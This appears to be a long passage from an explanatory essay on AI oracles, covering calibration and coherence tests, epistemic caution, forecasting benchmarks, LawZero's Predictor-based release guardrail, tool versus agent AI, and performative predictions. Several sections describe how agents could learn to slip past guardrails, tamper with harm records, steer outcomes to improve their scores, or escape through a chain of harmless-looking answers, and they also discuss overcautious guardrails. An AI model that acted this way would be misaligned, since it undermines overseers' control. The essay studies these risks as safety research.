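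Large relative errors in very small probabilities barely affect the usual measures of calibration. If an oracle reports 0.0001% when the true rate is 0.1%, it is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but this adds less than 0.001 to its calibration error even if it happens on every question.

### When nobody will ever know the answer

We never learn whether some statements are true. For example, we may never find out whether a minister knew about a leak, so we can't compare the oracle's probability with the truth. We can still check whether that probability is consistent with the oracle's other answers, as the paraphrase, contradiction and entailment tests for contextualized data do.

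Suppose the oracle gives 70% to "the minister knew" and 45% to "the minister did not know". These should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%, so at least one is wrong. Subtracting 7.5 points from each gives 62.5% and 37.5%. This lowers the summed Brier loss by about 0.011 whether or not she knew, so we can tell that the revised pair scores better without learning the answer.

We can also check the probabilities the oracle gives to conjunctions. If it gives 80% to "the minister knew" and 70% to "her adviser knew", the probability that both knew has to be between 50% and 70%. It can't be above 70% because both can't have known unless the adviser did, and it can't be below 50% because the chance that at least one of them didn't know is at most 20% plus 30%.

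An oracle could pass the weaker tests without doing any reasoning. If it answers 50% to everything, negations add up to 100%, paraphrases agree, and no conjunction is more likely than its parts. What catches it is a rule for splitting a statement into two cases:

P(X) = P(X and z) + P(X and not z).

For example, the probabilities of "the minister knew and her adviser knew" and "the minister knew and her adviser did not" should add up to the probability that the minister knew. The lazy oracle gives all three statements 50%, so the first two add up to 100% instead of 50%.

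*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests current frontier models on the law of total probability, a version of this rule that replaces each conjunction with a product:

P(X) = P(z) × P(X given z) + P(not z) × P(X given not z).

An oracle that answered 50% to every question, including the conditional ones, would pass this version, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The paper's check is intended for the Scientist AI, whose quick and slow estimates should agree in this way. Ordinary language models aren't trained to meet this condition, and earlier studies cited in the paper found that their probabilities break even the simple rules for negations and conjunctions.

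An oracle's probabilities must be coherent to match P_n, because P_n is coherent, but coherent probabilities can be far from the truth. An oracle could pass every test above by giving 100% to everything that happens in a long, consistent novel and 0% to everything that doesn't. Similarly, the rain forecaster could have started with a 20% or an 80% belief in the wet climate. Both starting points lead to coherent answers, 15% and 33%, and at most one of them is right.

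Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores once the events resolved. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign for questions that will never resolve. Consistency would be much less useful as the only training target, since a system could become consistent without becoming more accurate.

### Epistemic caution

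Bengio and colleagues are especially concerned about confident errors, and they define a property called epistemic caution to deal with them. Choose a number ρ between 0 and 1. The Predictor fails on a question if

Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P_n < 1 − ρ,

or if

Q < ρ/2 while P_n > ρ.

When ρ is 0.1, these are the failures already described for the confidence classifier, such as Q above 0.95 when P_n is below 0.90. If an engineer asks whether a bridge can carry heavier trains, and the evidence supports a probability of 85%, an answer of 97% is a failure. An answer of 93% is also too high, but it isn't confident enough to count as a failure. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every choice of ρ, the share of questions on which it fails approaches zero as training continues.

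As with the confidence classifier, the proof assumes that Q converges to P_n on the questions people ask. That amounts to assuming that training succeeds, which nobody has shown for a realistic system. We also can't tell from the result how much training is enough.

Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the questions people typically ask. The remaining failures may be rare, but they could all concern the same topic, such as a new pathogen. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare such cases to established theories that fail when an experiment reaches untested conditions. They suggest wider intervals for safety-critical uses. The guarantee also doesn't cover questions chosen deliberately to fool the Predictor, which the paper leaves outside its scope.

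The choice of ρ matters for small risks. If the chance of a deadly side effect is 0.1% under Q and 8% under P_n, this doesn't count as a failure at ρ = 0.1, because P_n would have to be above 10%. A test for rare harms would need a much smaller ρ. At ρ = 0.01, the same probabilities count as a failure, since Q is below 0.5% and P_n is above 1%.

Epistemic caution only compares Q with the posterior P_n, so it can't reveal that P_n itself is bad. Calibration tests can, because they compare the system's answers with the truth, but they only work on questions whose answers eventually become known.

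### How well current systems do

No one can run these tests on LawZero's Predictor yet, but there are plenty of results for language models. One of the most demanding tests is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, science and other subjects. Models give an answer and say how confident they are. The autumn 2026 results come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* and those for August 2025 from an older version of the page, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*. An encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists named models as of 1 May 2026:

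| Date | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Most accurate | 25.3% | 50 |
| August 2025 | Third most accurate | 20.3% | 34 |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| Autumn 2026 | Most accurate | 54.8% | 39 |
| Autumn 2026 | Second most accurate | 46.5% | 20 |

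Accuracy more than doubled in about a year, while calibration improved much less consistently. The most accurate model in 2026 has a larger calibration error than a 2025 model that got only a fifth of the questions right. The second most accurate model, with an error of 20, is much better calibrated than the first.

The error here is a root-mean-square error, unlike the expected calibration error in the worked table. It squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. For the invented oracle it would be 4.5 percentage points, compared with 2 for the ordinary average. A model would have an error of about 39 points, for example, if it was right 54.8% of the time and claimed about 94% confidence in every answer.

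These figures probably overstate how badly calibrated the models are on ordinary questions. Question writers could submit a short-answer question only if several leading models had got it wrong, which favours questions that mislead models. Mistakes in the official answers may also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's organisers partly replicated the finding. But people would use an oracle largely for questions that experts find hard, so the results are still worrying.

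Forecasting is closer to what an oracle would do, and progress there has been faster. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. In 2024 results quoted in *Foresight Arena* (2026), the best language model without access to a crowd forecast had a Brier score of 0.136, against 0.096 for the superforecasters. In a later comparison, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, the institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A test of equal accuracy between Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence intervals are wide, and the institute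 warns that the results may shift as more questions resolve.

The sharpest criticism comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the outcome. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human baseline comes from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answering new questions. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, which should help update the baseline. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far tend to be short-term and generated from datasets. Good results on such questions may not carry over to an unfamiliar crisis with little data.

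ForecastBench also includes questions from prediction markets, for which entrants receive the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the benchmark's 527 entrants did worse on these questions than they would have by repeating the price. None reliably beat the price after a correction for the number of entrants tested, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. This is partly because busy markets are already nearly calibrated, as *Foresight Arena* notes, so a better forecaster can gain only through resolution. The paper expects that improvement to be about 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score.

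AI systems have also improved in open tournaments. Bots trailed Metaculus's professional forecasters in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, according to figures in *AI forecasting in 2026*, though in one quarter the gap was small enough to be chance. In February 2026, Metaculus said the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In August, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies had cautioned in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. He also says that AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability or trust their own reasoning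 too much.

Most of these comparisons rank forecasters by accuracy, which doesn't show whether they are calibrated, as the example of the oracle that said 0.99 and 0.01 showed. KalshiBench measured both on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with a typical 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters on similar questions. It puts the superforecasters' calibration error at about 0.03 to 0.05 and describes the models' as much worse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* summarises the results on 300 Kalshi questions as showing that models were systematically overconfident and mostly did worse than predicting the base rate. The models are from 2025, so today's systems may well do better.

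A safety tool would mostly need to answer conditional questions about what happens if somebody carries out a particular plan. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. These forecasts are also hard to check. If nobody carries out the plan, the question never resolves, and the plans that people do carry out are likely to be the ones that looked safe.

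## Using the probabilities to release answers and block harmful actions

Before LawZero's scaffold releases an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate the probability that the answer will cause harm. The safety check therefore depends on the system's own probabilities. If the Predictor is too confident that an answer is harmless, the scaffold may release an answer it should have blocked, which is a more serious failure than a wrong weather forecast.

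### The release rule

The designers first name a harmful event, H, in ordinary language. For each question, the rule that Bengio and colleagues define then works like this:

1. The scaffold gets the Predictor's answer, q.
2. It asks the Predictor for the probability of H if it releases q.
3. It asks for the probability of H if it releases "noprediction" instead.
4. It converts both probabilities to log-odds and takes the increase that releasing q would cause. A decrease counts as zero.
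5. If the increase is at least α, a threshold the designers choose, it releases "noprediction". Otherwise it releases q.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and negative below that.

In LawZero's toxin example, the Predictor gives a 30% chance that releasing its 55% estimate for the recipe will lead to the harmful event. LawZero gives no figure for the risk if the scaffold stays silent, so assume it is 1%, and assume a threshold of 0.5. The table compares the correct estimate with a mistaken one:

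| Estimated risk if released | Log-odds if released | Log-odds if withheld | Increase | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | −0.85 | −4.60 | 3.75 | Withheld |
| 1.1% | −4.50 | −4.60 | 0.10 | Released |

In the second row, the user learns that the recipe will probably work. The 55% could be accurate, as could nearly all of the Predictor's other outputs. Epistemic caution would make such confident errors rare, but not impossible. Nobody can check the harm estimate directly, since that would require giving out toxin recipes and measuring the harm.

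Comparing two estimates from the same network removes some errors. If the Predictor doubles the odds of harm in both cases, the increase stays the same. The dangerous errors affect only one of the estimates, such as failing to account for what the user could do with the answer. Bengio and colleagues recommend a conservative threshold to allow for them. If designers can tolerate an increase of 0.5 and think the estimate could be off by 0.3, they should set α at 0.2.

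Ambiguity can also make the rule more cautious. Suppose an innocent-looking question has a 10% chance of having a dangerous meaning. The risk is 30% under that meaning and 1% otherwise, so the overall risk is 3.9%. This is an increase of about 1.4 on a natural-log scale over the 1% risk, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

When risks are small, a change in log-odds reflects the relative change in risk. Raising a risk from one in a million to two in a million increases the log-odds by 0.69, while raising it from 20% to 30% increases them by 0.54. A system that blocks any action that increases the log-odds of harm by more than 0.6 would therefore block the first action and allow the second. Designers would need different thresholds for different harms. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society should decide how much risk to accept for each kind of harm.

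### When plausible theories disagree about the danger

The Predictor's estimate of harm approximates an average over many causal models, so it can be low even when one plausible model predicts a high risk. Suppose five theories fit the data equally well. Under four of them, the risk of some action is 0.1%, and under the fifth it is 20%. The average is about 4%, so a guardrail that blocks only risks above 5% would allow the action, even though the real risk is 20% if the fifth theory is correct.

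*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for a guarantee that holds even then. It uses the example of a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the correct member can be outvoted. If it acts on the highest risk that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk. But some members are more credible than others, so the paper looks for a theory that is plausible and also predicts high risk.

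The simpler version of the method assumes independent data, where each observation comes separately from the same source. For each theory, the guardrail multiplies its posterior probability by the risk it predicts. It then uses the risk from the theory with the largest product:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted risk | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.006 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 0.030 |
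| C | 10% | 20% | 0.020 |

The average risk here is 5.6%, but the cautious estimate is 10%, from theory B. If the most probable theory, A, is true, the cautious estimate can't be too low, because a less probable theory can only have a larger product if it predicts a higher risk. With enough independent data, the true theory almost surely becomes the most probable, as long as the prior gave it some weight. Before then, the bound can fail. If C is true, the real risk is 20%, twice the cautious estimate. The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes.

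An agent's actions affect what it observes later, so its observations are not independent and the true theory may never become the most probable. But Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never drops below δ times its prior. They compare the inverse of the posterior to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could make money on average by buying the stock and waiting for that rise, so the chance must be 5% or less.

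A second guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps the plausible ones. A theory stays if its probability is at least k times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail then reports the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. With k = 0.2, it keeps A and B and reports 10%. With k = 0.05, it also keeps C and reports 20%.

For the guarantee to hold, k must be smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If that prior is 1% and the designers accept a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05), k has to be below 0.0005. In practice, nobody knows this prior. Under LawZero's suggested prior, a theory whose description is 100 bits longer than a rival's starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely. A k small enough to keep such a theory would also keep many absurd ones, some of which would predict disaster from harmless actions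 such as making tea. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution as an open problem.

A very inclusive guardrail could help when an agent is able to tamper with the system that records harm. Until the agent does so, "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" fit the data equally well, so more data can't settle which one the guardrail should use. With a small enough k, the guardrail would very probably keep both theories, and it could block the first tampering attempt if either theory counts tampering as harmful.

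The researchers tested these guardrails in a game with ten slot machines. Ten yes-or-no features describe each machine, and one of 1,024 possible hidden patterns determines which features pay. An agent plays up to 25 turns, learns from its winnings and favours machines with high expected rewards. But if a single reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The agent's goal therefore conflicts with its safety, as a company's pursuit of profit might.

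They ran 10,000 games for each setting and compared the cautious guardrails with one that averaged over the patterns and another that was given the true pattern. With k close to 0, the cautious guardrail for dependent data rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. It rejected few actions when k was close to 1, and the machines often exploded. For values in between, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than the averaging guardrail. The guardrail for independent data was also very conservative, though the game violates its assumptions.

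Each pattern started with a probability of one in 1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires k below about 0.00005. With k that small, the guardrail becomes nearly useless. The game was also unusually easy, since the true pattern was always on the list and there were few enough patterns to consider them all. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious bounds to a simple average with a strict threshold.

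LawZero's 2026 release rule uses the average. In the five-theory example, with a baseline risk of 0.1%, it would still block the action, because a rise from 0.1% to 4% is a large increase in log-odds. But if the alarming theory had a weight of only one in 1,000, the log-odds would increase by 0.18, and the answer would pass at a threshold of 0.5. This is reasonable if the weights are right, since the average is then the correct number for a calculation like the doctor's. The argument for a more cautious rule is that the weights depend partly on a prior that somebody chose.

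### Choosing the harm, and the cost of silence

Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of H to people, because it is a judgement about values. For example, H could be the event that the system has reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, or that money, computing power or political influence has become concentrated beyond a set level. They concede that a definition that could withstand a system searching for gaps in it would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. But they argue that H doesn't need to be perfect, because it affects the guardrail and the safety analysis but is not a goal that training rewards.

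Even so, a badly worded event can disable the check. If H is "somebody in the world dies of poisoning this year", its probability is almost 100% whatever the scaffold does, so releasing a toxin recipe barely changes it. A narrower event, such as "this user poisons somebody", works better but doesn't cover poisonings by the user's friends. The designers would need a long list of events, each with its own threshold, and LawZero has not said who should write the list.

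The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Suppose a doctor asks whether a certain dose of an antidote will save a patient who has minutes to live. If H includes the patient's death, releasing the answer lowers the risk, and the scaffold releases it. If H covers only deliberate poisonings, the scaffold may find only a small increase in risk. The rule doesn't weigh an answer's benefits, so it treats a lifesaving answer and a trivial one the same if they carry the same risk. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis.

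Withholding an output can be even worse when the system controls actions. An agent that stops halfway through switching a hospital to backup power could leave it without power. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for agents to have a conservative default action or policy, which someone has to design for each use.

A refusal may also reveal the information it was meant to withhold. Suppose a user submits twenty toxin recipes. The scaffold answers "1%" to nineteen of them, because a recipe that won't work is harmless, and refuses to answer the twentieth. The user now has a good idea which recipe works. If the refusal reveals nearly as much as the answer, a perfect Predictor would assign about the same risk to both. The increase in risk from answering would then be close to zero, so the scaffold would release the answer. To avoid this, the scaffold would have to refuse all questions of this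 kind, including those with harmless answers.

### Small risks that add up

In the slot-machine game, even the guardrail that used the true pattern often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed risks of up to 10% per turn. A 10% risk on every turn gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns.

An oracle could answer millions of questions. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a catastrophe by 0.01, which takes a risk of one in a million to about 1.01 in a million. No sensible threshold would block such an answer. But if 1,000 such increases add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and brings the risk to about 2%.

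Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase over a whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers anything. Obeying α on every question does not guarantee that the system stays below A_safe, even if the Predictor matches P_n perfectly, so they have to assume separately that it does or check this for each deployment.

One solution is to divide the total allowed risk equally among the answers. If A_safe is 0.5 and the system will give 1,000 answers, each may add at most 0.0005. With a million answers, the limit for each falls to 0.0000005, and no realistic Predictor could estimate risks that precisely. Another solution is to keep a running total of the risk from answers already given. Most answers, such as forecasts of rain in Montreal, would add almost nothing to it. But once the total reached A_safe, the scaffold would have to refuse every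 question with any risk, and a hostile user could cause this on purpose. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such schemes to future work.

The scaffold also has to detect when several harmless questions add up to a dangerous one, as they might if a user asked separately about each step of a dangerous recipe. The rule allows the scaffold to include past questions when it estimates harm, which would help if they all came from one account. If five people each asked about one step, the scaffold would have to combine their histories, which would raise privacy problems.

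### Tools and agents

A scaffold that blocks answers because of their consequences is already making choices. Bengio calls the guardrail "a kind of agentic thing" in his interview with 80,000 Hours, though its only goal is to avoid danger. People have argued for more than a decade about whether AI systems can be useful without having more agency than this.

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, for neglecting what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. The program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Karnofsky suggested that a much more intelligent system could work the same way. It would calculate which action best served some purpose and explain the result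 to a person, whereas an agent would carry out the action itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that the comparison does not hold for harder problems. Drivers mostly want to arrive quickly, and they can easily understand a route. A plan to cure a disease or reform an economy has far more consequences than anyone can read through, so the system has to choose which plans to consider and which consequences to mention. If it leaves out a consequence that people would have objected to, their approval provides little protection. In his view, building a safe tool would require much of the same understanding of human values as building a safe agent.

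The Predictor avoids part of this objection because it judges statements that someone else supplies and does not search for plans. However, a user or program can still use it to search by asking about a million plans and picking the one with the best score.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents will outcompete tools even if tools are safer. His first reason was that a person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, so a firm that lets its system act directly will be faster and cheaper. His second was that agency makes a system more intelligent, since it can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem.

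The market has so far favoured Gwern's side. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, says the demand for agents was until recently the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI. Bengio accepts that people want agents and are building them, and says he should have explained better how his design could help.

### Building an agent on an honest Predictor

Bengio's short-term plan is to use the Predictor as a guardrail around agents that other companies have built. He told 80,000 Hours that companies now use either small classifiers or full-sized language models as monitors. An agent may be more capable than a small classifier and find ways around it. A full-sized language model is more capable, but nobody can be sure that it is honest. Training a Predictor as large as the agent would roughly double the computing needed, although Bengio thinks a guardrail could be smaller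 because it specialises in predicting harm.

The longer-term plan is to build the agent from the Predictor itself. Ordinary code would propose actions and ask how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. Take the hospital that wants fewer infections, with some invented numbers and a risk limit of 1%:

| Action | Chance that infections fall | Chance of serious harm |
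| --- | --- | --- |
| Reorder supplies | 40% | 0.1% |
| Rewrite the staff rota | 55% | 0.5% |
| Close a ward | 80% | 6% |

The code discards the third action and chooses the second. If the code can also edit the rota, the whole system is an agent, even though the Predictor has only answered six questions. People can read the system's goal and risk limit in the code, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning may have goals that nobody can see.

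This kind of search is much more likely to find errors in the harm estimates than ordinary questions are. Suppose the guardrail wrongly clears one harmful action in every 1,000, and its errors are independent. If a program tries ten harmful actions, there is about a 1% chance that at least one gets through. If it tries 5,000, the chance is over 99%. A program trained to anticipate the guardrail would need far fewer attempts, because it would learn which harmful actions the guardrail clears.

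Bengio thinks the guardrail cannot win if it and the agent are trained separately as opponents, because every neural network makes errors. He proposes using one network for both and training them together, so that the agent is not over-optimised where the guardrail is unreliable. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the scaffold would reject actions whose harm estimates were too uncertain. This is sensible, but it depends on the network giving high uncertainty where its harm estimates are wrong. A network that estimates a 30% risk at 1.1% may also assign high confidence to that estimate.

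He also answers Gwern's point about learning. An honest Predictor can be used to estimate how informative an experiment would be. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and an experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result under one and a 10% chance under the other. On average, the result would remove a little over half of the uncertainty about which theory is right. An experiment with a 50% chance of a positive result under both theories would remove none. The scaffold could compare thousands of experiments this way, discard the dangerous ones and recommend or run the most informative. The Predictor would still have no goal of learning, because the code would choose the experiments.

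Another worry is that the agent may lack practical skill. Wiblin points out that language models knew a great deal before they could reliably navigate a web page, and that teaching them to do so took a lot of extra training. Bengio replies that the Predictor could learn from records of other agents' actions and their results, without acting itself. The agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which he says LawZero can't afford. No published experiment yet shows that such an agent would be competitive.

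It is also unclear how far the safety guarantees would extend to it. In April, Bengio said that the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety could be reused for an agent, but in the July paper, he and his colleagues leave the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work. Their theorem on dangerous Predictors covers harm from hidden goals in the Predictor, but not questions designed to fool the system or interactions between several Predictors. Bengio also says that the guarantees would be lost if developers fine-tuned an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

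The guarantees also don't cover misuse. An honest Predictor would help a poisoner choose a method as accurately as it would help a doctor choose a treatment, and only a guardrail that the system's owner can switch off prevents this. Bengio acknowledges that somebody could remove the guardrail or tell the system to preserve itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than accidental loss of control, partly because he believes he has found a way to prevent the latter. To guard against misuse, he looks to international agreements under which no single party would decide how to use the most powerful systems.

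## Answering questions when the answer changes the outcome

A newspaper asks an oracle how likely a certain bank is to suffer a run this month, and prints the answer. The higher the number, the more depositors withdraw their money. Say that when the paper prints a probability of q, the chance of a run becomes

0.1 + 0.8q.

Suppose a paper prints the chance of an event, and readers' reactions change that chance. If the paper prints 20%, the chance becomes 26%, and if it prints 80%, the chance becomes 74%. Only a forecast of 50% is still true after people have read it. A forecast that affects the probability of the event it describes is called a performative prediction, and one that remains true once announced is called self-consistent.

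### How honest scoring can reward steering

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the report doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose the developers overlook this and score the printed forecasts with the Brier loss. As before, the expected loss is the squared gap between the forecast and the real chance, p, plus p(1 − p), but p now depends on the forecast:

| Printed forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Squared gap | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
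| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The self-consistent forecast has the highest expected loss. A forecast of 0% or 100% is off by ten points, but it makes the outcome so much easier to predict that the expected loss is still lower. An oracle that minimised its loss would therefore either calm the depositors or start a panic. Both earn the same score, so the scoring gives it no reason to save the bank.

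The logarithmic loss doesn't solve the problem. It rules out forecasts of 0% and 100%, because a wrong answer would then incur an infinite loss, but the forecasts with the lowest expected loss are still about 4% and 96%. If the paper prints 4%, the real risk is about 13%.

The problem also arises when forecasts have much less influence. For a sturdier bank, where the chance of a run is 0.24 + 0.2q, the self-consistent forecast is 30%. Lowering the forecast to 29% adds only 0.00006 to the squared gap but reduces the uncertainty term by 0.0008. The best score comes from a forecast of about 23%, which leaves a real risk of about 29%, and an error of five or six points could easily be mistaken for an honest one.

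Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast can differ from the probabilities that result from reporting it. This can happen even when only one forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it matches the probabilities it leads to. If the effect of forecasts on outcomes varies smoothly and at random, a self-consistent forecast strictly between 0% and 100% almost never has the best score. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, treating each list of five probabilities as a point in space.

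*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in one model of yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that, for such questions, if the influence of forecasts has a known limit, some rule brings the best forecast as close to self-consistency as one likes. However, the penalties then vary enormously. A small error near 67% might be penalized vastly more than the same error near 50%, so a network could remain inaccurate near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero in every case.

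### How developers use the outcomes

The term "performative prediction" comes from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who distinguished two kinds of solution. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when we count its effect on the data. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data its release produces, if we treat those data as fixed. For the first bank, the optimal forecasts are 0% and 100%, and the stable one is 50%.

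Developers could reach the stable forecast by retraining repeatedly. If the first version forecasts 90% for many such banks, 82% of them suffer runs. A second version trained on those results forecasts 82%, which leads to runs at about 76% of the banks, and after ten rounds the forecast falls to about 54%. Training doesn't reward any version for steering outcomes, because each one learns from outcomes that have already happened.

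If the developers instead release ten versions in ten cities and keep the one with the lowest loss, they will tend to keep a version that prints extreme forecasts. In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of incentive in learning systems that change the data they later receive. In small simulations, including one of content recommendation, they found that adding an outer loop that adjusts learners based on their performance could lead the learners to exploit such changes, even though nobody had written that aim into the objective. They proposed moving learners between environments during training so that a learner would not benefit from the changes it had caused.

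Oesterheld and colleagues later worked out how far such incentives can distort a probability. In LawZero's 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues respond to these incentives by forbidding developers to choose between versions of the Predictor based on prediction errors made after release. Developers may add outcomes observed later to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

### Several consistent forecasts, or none

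More than one forecast may be self-consistent, so self-consistency may not determine which to give. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of failure would each be accurate once announced. A low forecast keeps depositors calm, while a high one makes them rush to withdraw. Retraining would lead to 10% if the first version's forecast was below 60%, and to 90% if it was above. Whether the bank probably survives would then depend on what the first version happened to forecast, even if no one steered the outcome on purpose.

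Bengio and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a number moves up or down by one at each step. If the oracle announces that the probability of an upward move is anywhere from 25% to 75%, that becomes the real probability. The oracle could therefore announce 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. Starting from zero, the number would reach 10 in about 20 steps on average and then stay nearby. Every announced probability would be correct, so no test of calibration could detect the steering.

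LawZero's formal version of consequence-invariance gives some protection here because it requires a Predictor to treat mirror-image situations alike. Any upward pull at +5 must come with an equal downward pull at −5, which rules out steering the number to +10 from every starting point. The requirement still allows steering it to zero, since zero is its own mirror image.

In other cases, no forecast is self-consistent. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of a large wave is above 50%, and the wave comes unless they act. A forecast of 80% therefore prevents the wave, and a forecast of 30% guarantees it. With repeated retraining, the forecast would alternate between 0% and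 100% forever.

This can happen only because the response jumps at 50%. If the resulting probability changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one self-consistent forecast always exists. But real policies often have cut-offs, and warnings are most useful when they lead people to prevent the predicted event.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle removes the reward for steering by separating the answers people read from the answers that earn rewards. Chance decides what happens to each answer:

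- Usually, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read its answer.
- Occasionally, the answer stays hidden from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

Since the oracle is rewarded only for hidden answers, its best policy is to report the probability the event would have if nobody read the forecast. If the first bank has a 20% chance of a run when the paper prints nothing, the oracle reports 20%, but printing that forecast raises the chance to 26%.

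Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the prediction if people did. A company with a fixed profit of 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. A self-consistent prediction for that company would have been 10.5, well above the 6 that the oracle was trained to predict.

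Whether this error matters depends on why somebody is asking. An engineer who wants to know whether a dam will fail if nobody intervenes needs the counterfactual answer, even if her repairs then prevent the failure. A depositor who wants to know whether his bank will survive after everyone has read the newspaper needs a probability that accounts for how readers react. Jobst Heitzig, who proposes an alternative discussed below, objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because its premise becomes false as soon as someone reads the answer.

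The design also limits what people can ask, because an automatic system has to be able to score the answer. A question about a medical treatment works only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if 1% of answers are hidden, 10,000 questions provide 100 training examples. When an answer is hidden, the operators also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could anticipate that they would and would then be predicting a world in which people read the second oracle's forecast.

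In return, the oracle can't earn more reward by influencing readers, as long as it can't manipulate the automatic scorer. Its answers still affect what depositors do, and the people who choose the questions and decide which answers to publish can still steer events.

### Choosing from a short list

People can read every answer a low-bandwidth oracle gives, but it can choose only from a list of answers that the designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". Its reward depends on what happens next. The designers must ensure that it optimizes only the reward for its current answer, since a series of individually harmless answers could add up to a plan for escape.

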